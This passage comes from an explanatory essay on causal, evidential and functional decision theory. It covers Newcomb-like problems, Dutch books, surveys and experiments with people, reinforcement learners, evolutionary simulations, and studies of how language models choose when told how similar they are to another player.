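and the buyer purchases a box. But whichever one he buys, the seller foresaw it three times in four, and his average result is

¼ × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

He can work this out before he pays. Followers of EDT and FDT keep their money.

The problem resembles Death in Damascus, but the agent has a safe option that costs nothing. Rachel could say that $1,000 was the most she could get. A buyer who opens an empty box can't say anything similar, because he would have done better by buying the other box or by walking away. A causal decision theorist might answer that people who decline miss a bargain, since the seller has usually foreseen their refusal and filled both boxes. They do, but if they became people who buy, the seller could foresee their purchases too.

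Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday, buy a box, and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays it. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

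Like the follower of EDT who pays not to see Wells's light, the buyer pays to prevent a choice that his own theory will recommend. But she pays to avoid evidence that would change her mind, whereas he learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday and loses no influence over the boxes, which the seller has already filled. On Monday he forecasts Tuesday's purchase and counts the seller's accuracy against it, but on Tuesday he treats the purchase as his own choice and ignores that accuracy. Oesterheld and Conitzer think his inconsistency is worse than the familiar ones, where something happens in between that could justify a change of plan.

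Supporters of CDT could reply that a seller couldn't predict them, but she only needs to do slightly better than chance. If she is right 55 percent of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3, a CDT buyer still values at least one of the boxes at 5 cents or more above its price, but loses 5.5 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 percent more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

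If the buyer chose by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict, he would avoid losing money on average, since he would find the $3 at least half the time. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box that looks better, and it allows him to break ties in a predictable way. A seller who can see him toss a coin could also respond by emptying both boxes, which would give him a reason not to toss it and return him to the original problem.

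They could instead call the bet irrelevant, like a test of a car under water. But Newcomb's problem is no more realistic, so it would then be odd to keep treating it as an important test. Or they could accept the loss and question what Dutch books prove. But Oesterheld and Conitzer note that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected value, as CDT does, are themselves Dutch books.

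The last option that keeps two-boxing is to change CDT. One proposal allows only choices that still look best once the agent is sure of making them, but none of the buyer's three options meets this condition. Another has him choose a plan on Monday and keep to it. That saves the 20 cents, but he still buys a box if the seller approaches him only once. A third lets him consider several probability distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected payoff across them. Each box is probably empty on one of these distributions, so he declines to buy. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 on all of them, so he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The bet therefore counts heavily against standard CDT, which assigns a single probability to each state, but it doesn't refute two-boxing.

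### A theory built on success

If we judge decision theories by how rich their followers become, EDT is not the obvious winner. Greene points out that EDT does well in Newcomb's problem but not in the version with transparent boxes, where its followers take both boxes and usually find the prize box empty. He calls theories "success-first" if they are designed to do well in both versions and elsewhere.

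Greene compares decision theorists to researchers testing a drug, who vary the treatment and hold other causes fixed. In Newcomb's problem, if we vary the act and hold the forecast fixed, people who take both boxes always get $1,000 more. If we instead vary the decision theory that people use, and let this affect the forecast, people whose theory recommends one box get richer. Both experiments measure causes and effects. Greene therefore thinks that one-boxers and two-boxers who care about causes can agree about how to calculate expected value while disagreeing about what to vary.

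Greene requires a proper test of decision theories to use agents with accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, whose rewards depend on their theory only through what it leads them to do. He doubts that any theory would do best in every such test. He also requires a success-first theory to let Susan smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because neither her act nor her theory affects whether she has the lesion.

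None of the existing theories fully satisfies Greene. Gauthier's doesn't specify the time from which we should judge a plan. McClennen's agents carry out their earlier resolutions, so they do well only if they had some warning. Greene says Meacham's theory lets Susan smoke only in its causal version. That version uses the probabilities an agent starts with, before she has any evidence, so its advice about Newcomb's problem depends on how likely she would then think it that the Predictor hasn't yet made its forecast. Nobody knows how to assign that probability. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid the difficulty, since it doesn't refer to times or causes.

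FDT would also apply beyond Greene's causal experiments. If a Predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, her decision theory could not have caused it. Greene says we would then be testing whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. FDT still recommends taking one box if the forecast depended on what her decision procedure would output.

Greene tests theories rather than acts because it seems odd for rationality to make people less successful once we set aside differences in luck, ability and belief. A causal decision theorist can agree that this is odd and still think it happens. Greene's experiments clarify what each side is measuring, but they can't show which measure an agent should use to decide what to do.

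### Is it the act or the way of deciding that is rational?

Chappell adapts a story of Derek Parfit's to argue that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that is irrational to act on. A man straps on a bomb and tells his neighbour to shine his shoes, or he will blow them both up. The neighbour can see that the man always carries out his threats, so he shines the shoes. Later the neighbour takes a pill that makes him ignore threats at any cost. The man can see this and leaves him alone. Then one day the man slips up and threatens him again. The neighbour ignores the threat, and they both die. Chappell thinks that taking the pill was sensible but ignoring the last threat was disastrously foolish.

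Bentham's Bulldog takes the same side in his 2026 essay against FDT. He says decision theory is about which acts are wise, not about which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. He imagines that everyone falls into a deep sleep and a Predictor wakes only those who would cut off a leg thirty years later, for no further benefit. It is clearly good to be such a person. But thirty years later she is already awake, and he thinks it would be crazy for her to cut off her leg.

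Defenders of FDT reply that a way of deciding is rational if it does well, and that an act is rational if it comes from such a way of deciding. Commenters on Chappell's essay add that some of his other examples are beside the point. In one, a demon tortures anybody who reasons well enough, so he responds to how people think rather than to what they would do. That objection doesn't apply to the man with the bomb, who cares only whether his neighbour would give in. In that case, supporters of FDT have to say that the neighbour made a good bet and lost, as Demski says about the agent in Bomb.

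Part of this dispute is about what "rational" means. Both sides agree that an agent who hears of Newcomb's problem early enough should become a one-boxer, that one-boxers get richer, and that once the boxes' contents are fixed, taking both pays $1,000 more than taking one. Bentham's Bulldog allows that something like FDT might describe the dispositions it is good to have. If one person calls the one-boxer's disposition "rational" and another calls it "useful", and they agree about everything else, they could settle the matter by using a different word for each sense of "rational".

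But the two sides disagree about more than the word "rational". They give opposite advice to an agent who first hears of the boxes after the forecast and has to take one or both. Even if we had two words for "rational", she would still have to decide which advice to follow. They also disagree about how to build a successor. A program that follows CDT would write one that makes an exception for Predictors that have already examined the original program, and a program that follows FDT would not. Whether the forecast would have been different if the agent's procedure had given another output isn't a verbal question either. FDT needs an answer to it, and FDT's critics say it has none. And when the man with the bomb makes his last threat, Chappell thinks the neighbour should shine the man's shoes, while a supporter of FDT who thinks such slips are rare enough would say the neighbour should refuse.

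## Testing people, learning algorithms and language models

In a thought experiment, the author stipulates what the agent would do. With a real person, a learning algorithm or a language model, the experimenter has to find out, and asking the agent may give the wrong answer. Cora, in the earlier example, says that she will take both boxes and then takes one. A survey records only what people say, while an experiment with real payoffs records what they do on one occasion. If the experimenter can put the same agent in the same situation many times, how often it makes each choice comes close to measuring its disposition, at least for that situation.

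### Surveys and imaginary money

The largest survey of philosophers' opinions is the 2020 PhilPapers survey, described in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023). According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39.0 percent of those who answered the question about Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2 percent favoured one box, and 30.8 percent gave some other answer (people could endorse more than one). Of 1,785 respondents, 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about it, more than for any other main question in the survey. Among the 48 decision theorists, 73 percent favoured two boxes and 21 percent one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online analysis of the data.

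These figures measure opinion about which choice is right. A causal decision theorist who answered "two boxes" might still take only one, because she committed herself to it years ago or because she loses her nerve with a possible million at stake. The question also left out the prizes and the Predictor's accuracy, so respondents may have had different versions of the problem in mind.

Researchers have also asked non-philosophers to imagine the choice, and the results vary widely. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that 17 of 19 participants in a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larson took one box. The paper's own two studies used a game show that offers you $1,000. A machine that has never been wrong in two million predictions has already paid $1 million into your bank account if it predicted that you would refuse the offer. In the first study, 84.8 percent of 99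 people refused, which is equivalent to taking one box, but in the second only 33.7 percent of 92 did.

The researchers had changed three things between the studies. They added a sentence saying that the machine uses information collected before the show, to discourage the idea that the choice affects the past. They recruited people through a different website. They also asked four comprehension questions instead of two, so that participants had to work out what they would get both if the machine was right and if it was wrong. The researchers suspect that the extra questions mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had also described a Predictor that used past information and still found a majority for one box. That is plausible, but the design can't separate the effects of the three changes. The researchers also excluded about 71 percent of participants in each study, mostly for failing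 attention checks or misunderstanding one of the stories, so the percentages describe an unusually careful minority.

The same studies tested whether two-boxers think like causal decision theorists. Participants imagined waking after a night out, unable to remember what they had chosen, and said which choice they would rather learn they had made. Joyce's Rachel would take the $1,000 but would rather learn that she had refused it, because that would mean she was probably rich. In the second study, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the money. Some may only have wanted to sound consistent. Still, people can take both boxes without drawing CDT's distinction between the better choice and the better news, so we can't infer their decision procedure from their choice.

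### Choices with real payoffs

Real payoffs were at stake in the experiment by Shafir and Tversky that came up earlier, from *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). As Neal describes it, the Newcomb problem came at the end of a 40-minute session and offered the 40 participants 20 points in one box and perhaps 250 in another. They read that a program from MIT had been analysing their choices throughout the session and had already predicted this one. They also read that 92 percent of earlier one-boxers had found the 250 points, compared with 17 percent of two-boxers. Taking one box was therefore worth

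0.92 × 250 = 230 points

under EDT, and taking both was worth

0.17 × 250 + 20 = 62.5 points

Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky thought these people were acting as if they could influence a forecast that was already fixed, without believing they could. They called this quasi-magical thinking, and connected it with their finding that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know what the other player did, although they would defect if they knew the other player had cooperated, and also if they knew the other player had defected.

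A follower of EDT would also have taken one box, so the result alone doesn't show that anyone was thinking magically. It also doesn't show that people follow EDT when large sums are at stake. The program didn't exist, and Neal points out that with only about a dollar at stake, participants had little reason to question its claimed record or to think for long. Ahmed suggested that they might have expected the program to detect their initial inclinations. In that case EDT would recommend both boxes to anyone who could feel her own inclination, though Neal sees little evidence that participants expected this.

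*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 people, who were not given a claimed record for the predictor. One box always held $1, and the other held $3 or nothing. Some participants read that an AI system had predicted their choice and filled the second box accordingly, and others read that a random device had determined its contents. In a third study, participants chose in imaginary situations, such as whether to decline a job interview when another employer might have predicted that they would attend it. The table gives the share who took one box or made the equivalent choice.

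| | No real or claimed forecast | AI forecast | Human expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, February 2025 (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% | Not tested |
| Second study, December 2025 to January 2026 (601 people), without interaction | 15.3% | 45.0% | Not tested |
| Second study, with interaction | 15.3% | 42.0% | Not tested |
| Third study, March 2026 (303 people), imaginary situations | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

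The one-boxers in the first column were probably confused, careless or playing for fun, since no theory recommends leaving a dollar behind when a random device has filled the other box. Belief in a forecast raised the one-boxing rate above this baseline by 15 percentage points in the first study and nearly 30 in the second. Chatting with the "Predictor" beforehand made no significant difference. This chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, asked people about their purchases and attitude to luck, then hinted that it knew what they would do.

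Naito and Shirado attribute the extra one-boxing to evidential reasoning, but their own figures make this doubtful. With prizes of $1 and $3, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the forecast is more than two-thirds likely to be right. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62 percent on average. At 62.1 percent, one-boxing is worth $1.86 under EDT and two-boxing $2.14. FDT also recommends two-boxing, since even if the whole correlation came from her decision procedure, an agent would gain only about 73 cents by giving up the dollar. Some participants may have been much more confident than the average, but one-boxers did not rate the AI significantly more accurate than two-boxers did. Many one-boxers seem to have followed none of the three theories, or to have cared about something besides the money.

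The AI made no forecasts. In the first study, the software always put $3 in the box, so all one-boxers got a dollar less than they could have. In a fourth study, 201 people played five rounds against an "AI" that always forecast one box or always forecast two, and they learned after each round what it had forecast. When the AI always forecast two boxes, one-boxing fell but was still 30.6 percent in the last round. Even under CDT, someone who thought the AI was learning from her choices would have had a reason to take one box early on, but not in a round she knew was the last.

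Across both groups, the share of correct forecasts rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent over the five rounds because the people changed their behaviour, while the software never changed its forecasts. Someone who saw only the record would have thought the AI was getting better at predicting them.

An experimenter could make real forecasts instead. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, a 2015 experiment, used people's mouse movements to predict 73 percent of their choices before they made them. That is far above the 50.05 percent needed for EDT to recommend one box with the traditional prizes. But movements made while someone is thinking about the boxes may reveal a half-made choice, whereas Newcomb's Predictor must finish predicting before the person choosing begins her final deliberation. Neal's statistical Predictor would meet that condition.

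### Algorithms that learn from rewards

An experimenter can read a learning algorithm's disposition directly from the program. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts and receives rewards. A value-based learner estimates how much reward each act brings and comes to favour the act with the highest estimate. Researchers normally assume that the reward depends on the situation and the act. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the reward also depends directly on the learner's policy, which here includes the probability of choosing each act. The paper calls such a problem a Newcomblike decision process.

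Their everyday example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and the careful days may look better because there are fewer accidents. But if a manufacturer sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn this and cut in front of them. The daily experiment misses this effect of a careful policy because it only measures the effect of careful acts while the car's reputation stays fixed.

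Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem puts 10 units of reward in the opaque box and 5 in the visible one. Let x be the probability that the learner takes one box. The Predictor knows x and fills the opaque box with that probability. One-boxing then brings an average of 10x, two-boxing brings 10x + 5, and the policy as a whole brings

x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

| Probability of one-boxing | Average reward for one-boxing | Average reward for two-boxing | Average for the policy |
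|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the learner starts by choosing each option half the time. It finds that two-boxing yields 5 more, so it two-boxes more often. The Predictor then fills the box less often, which lowers the average payoff of each option, but two-boxing still yields 5 more. The learner keeps shifting towards two-boxing until it always takes both boxes and gets 5 a round, half of what a committed one-boxer would get. It ends up following CDT, though nobody programmed it to, because it compares acts under its current policy and two-boxing always has the higher average.

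Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a policy ratifiable if every act it uses is a best act for an agent with that policy. If a learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose only the acts it rates highest, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. With any other policy, it would eventually learn that one of the acts it uses is worse than another, and it would change its policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so such a learner can't settle on the best policy.

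This result need not hold for a learner that stops experimenting. Its estimates then need to be accurate only for the acts it keeps using, so a learner that always takes one box may never discover that two-boxing would pay more. It gets 10 a round because it has stopped experimenting, which gives little reason to think it has a better decision theory.

A ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards and the next situation change smoothly with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death knows the traveller's probabilities but not how her random choice will turn out. Survival earns a reward of 10, and travelling carries no penalty. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city with equal probability. One common kind of learner, which picks its highest-rated act except in occasional random trials,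 can't settle on this policy because at any moment it strongly favours one city.

Another kind, the softmax learner, chooses acts with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimated values, and gradually becomes less random. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variation in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If a is the probability of going to Aleppo, then Damascus is worth 10a and Aleppo 10 − 5a. These are equal when a is two-thirds, and the learner reliably reached that policy if its randomness decreased slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem with three acts and proved that softmax learners almost surely never settle on a policy in it. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss subtracts ten times as many points as a win adds, and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities, their simulated learners kept cycling between the three moves. They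 suspect, but have not proved, that these learners would never settle either.

The same algorithm can learn the opposite choice if the Predictor works differently. Bell and colleagues mention in a footnote that most versions of Newcomb's problem have a Predictor that forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and an agent who can't randomise unpredictably. Those versions are ordinary learning problems. With an accurate Predictor and the traditional prizes, the algorithm would learn to take one box, because doing so brings far more on average. An observer might therefore call the algorithm evidential after seeing only that experiment, or causal after seeing only the one in the table.

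### Ranking and selecting policies

A program can avoid the trap in the table by estimating the value of whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such a program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them. It finds each policy's worst expected payoff across those hypotheses, then chooses the policy whose worst expected payoff is highest.

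In their Newcomb test, the visible box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. If the Predictor's accuracy is α and the agent one-boxes with probability p, the Predictor forecasts one box with probability

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore adds (2α − 1) × $10 to the expected contents of the opaque box and costs $1. The gain exceeds the cost when the accuracy α is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

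The test can't establish Aryal and colleagues' claim that their agent makes the right choice for the right reason, while EDT makes it for the wrong one. The programmers gave the agent the prizes, the accuracy and the rule, so it had nothing to learn and no rival hypotheses to be cautious about. Any program that ranked policies by average payoff, including one modelled on Yudkowsky's Gloria, would have done the same.

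The agent's caution did matter in a different test, which had no Predictor. In that test, the option with the higher usual reward could carry a rare loss of 1,000. When almost every simulated world had this trap, an ordinary learner that began 99 percent confident its world was safe had a catastrophe rate of 65 percent, compared with 4 percent for the infra-Bayesian agent. When almost every world was safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it a median of 39.6 units short of the best policy, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary learner with a correct starting belief.

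Natural selection also acts on dispositions, since an animal's offspring inherit its tendencies and not its individual acts. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated 10,000 players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. A third of the players always defect, as CDT recommends, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Each player gets a signal that identifies the opponent's type correctly 90 percent of the time. FDT players cooperate only when the signal identifies the opponent as another FDT player.

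In the first generation, followers of FDT averaged 6.8 a game, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. At the end of each generation, Topper copied 1 percent of the players, favouring high earners, removed 1 percent, favouring low earners, and changed the type of 0.1 percent at random. FDT came to dominate. When he made the signal less accurate, FDT still came to dominate, but only if the accuracy was at least about 65 percent. At 60 percent or below, followers of FDT always defected and spread no faster than the defectors. FDT could also take over when it started as a small minority, but only because random changes kept adding to its numbers. Without those changes, the defectors kept about nine-tenths of the population.

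FDT benefits a great deal from the fact that the players' signals show which theory they follow and can't be faked. Suppose a single defector gave off the same signals as a follower of FDT. It would get 4 from the defectors and 10 from the cooperators. Followers of FDT would trust it 90 percent of the time, so it would average 9.4 against them and 7.8 overall, more than anyone else. It would benefit in the same way as the mistaken promiser in the desert.

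Topper's second game, the transparent Newcomb problem, avoids this weakness because the signal identifies what the player would do on seeing the full box. With prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and 99 percent accuracy, followers of FDT average 9,910 and followers of CDT 1,100, and FDT quickly takes over. FDT also quickly dominated three of six further runs with random prizes and random accuracy above 50 percent. Causal decision theorists already accept that a disposition to one-box earns more, so these results do not settle the philosophical dispute, though Topper hoped that results like them would. The simulation adds only a measure of how fast that disposition can spread when the environment rewards it.

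### Language models

Researchers can ask a language model which choice it favours, much as philosophers were asked in the PhilPapers survey. They can also give it the same decision repeatedly, with no memory of earlier attempts, and count how often it makes each choice.

Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) took the first approach, with a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some test skill and have answers that all sides should accept, such as what CDT recommends in a particular case. Others test attitude by asking for a judgement on which decision theorists disagree. The skill questions help a researcher tell a model that prefers two boxes from one that has misunderstood the problem. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, credit this work as the first to establish that more capable models express attitudes more favourable to EDT. They add that Anthropic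 found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. Like the survey of philosophers, these questions measure opinions, which may not match what a model does when it has something to gain.

In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues reported how nine models played five games, including a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and sampled each decision ten times. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The table shows how the models responded in the prisoner's dilemma as the stated similarity rose.

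| Model | Response as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switches sharply from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Moves from always defecting to always cooperating over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defects at 0 percent and always cooperates at 100 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates more, up to 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, then falls back to 0 |
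| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | Mixes both choices at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

The first six models reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. Claude Haiku's peak of 70 percent represents only seven of ten decisions, so its exact height is uncertain. Ten samples are enough to distinguish the models that always cooperate at 100 percent from those that never do.

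The models' written reasoning often matches their play. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, and defected even at 100 percent, as a follower of CDT would. Other models treated the score as the probability that the other player would choose as they did, and used it to calculate expected payoffs. Arguments of the form "we will both reason alike, so I should cooperate" became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of the transcripts. Concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent, so the cooperating models seem to have been pursuing their own payoff. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, classified the reasoning by looking for 17 kinds of justification.

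Kundu and colleagues describe this reasoning with a simple formula. A player who considers changing her choice assumes that the other player will make the same change with a probability equal to the similarity score. A score of 0 gives ordinary game theory, and a score of 100 percent is like playing against an exact copy. In their prisoner's dilemma, any score above 50 percent makes mutual cooperation the only stable shared strategy, so the models needed somewhat higher scores than the formula requires.

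Both EDT and FDT can recommend cooperating with a similar player, but only if the similarity bears on how that player will choose. To test whether language models make this distinction, Kundu and colleagues told them that their similarity score came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, personality tests, Newcomb-like questions, and two random sources, the players' coin tosses and die rolls. The source made little difference to most models' choices. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated on the basis of matching random sequences. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated the random scores as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent.

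Other changes that should have been irrelevant also affected play. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the same comparison as a measure of difference. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. A model can therefore give a respectable evidential argument but apply it to a number that provides no evidence. Such a model is closer to following the rule "cooperate when told that we are alike" than to following EDT. A 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln is more encouraging. According to Kundu and colleagues' summary, models that learned whether the other player would reach the same conclusion responded to the expected shared reasoning, not to whether the other player was the same model.

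When the researchers calculated a similarity score from two models' answers to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, the answers often disagreed and the models defected almost every time. When each model instead read the other's answers and explanations and estimated the similarity itself, the scores were high and the models often cooperated. A model that overestimates how closely another player's decision follows its own will cooperate with players who exploit it.

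Kundu and colleagues warn that such results may not last, because later models may examine the scores more critically and published tests with made-up scores become less useful once models can recognise them. They also chose several models for their low cost, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

A sharper test would compare the decision theory a model says it follows with what it chooses in the same problem. The experimenter could ask about its theory in one set of runs and offer it the boxes in another, so that stating an opinion didn't influence the choice. She could also act as a real Predictor by first running the model on identical instructions and filling the opaque box according to what it chose. If its answers varied between runs, she would know the probability of each choice but not which it would make next, as in Bell and colleagues' version of the problem. She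 should then vary the wording and include a control in which a coin toss determines whether the opaque box is filled. A model that follows EDT or FDT should take only the opaque box when the Predictor fills it, and both boxes in the control.
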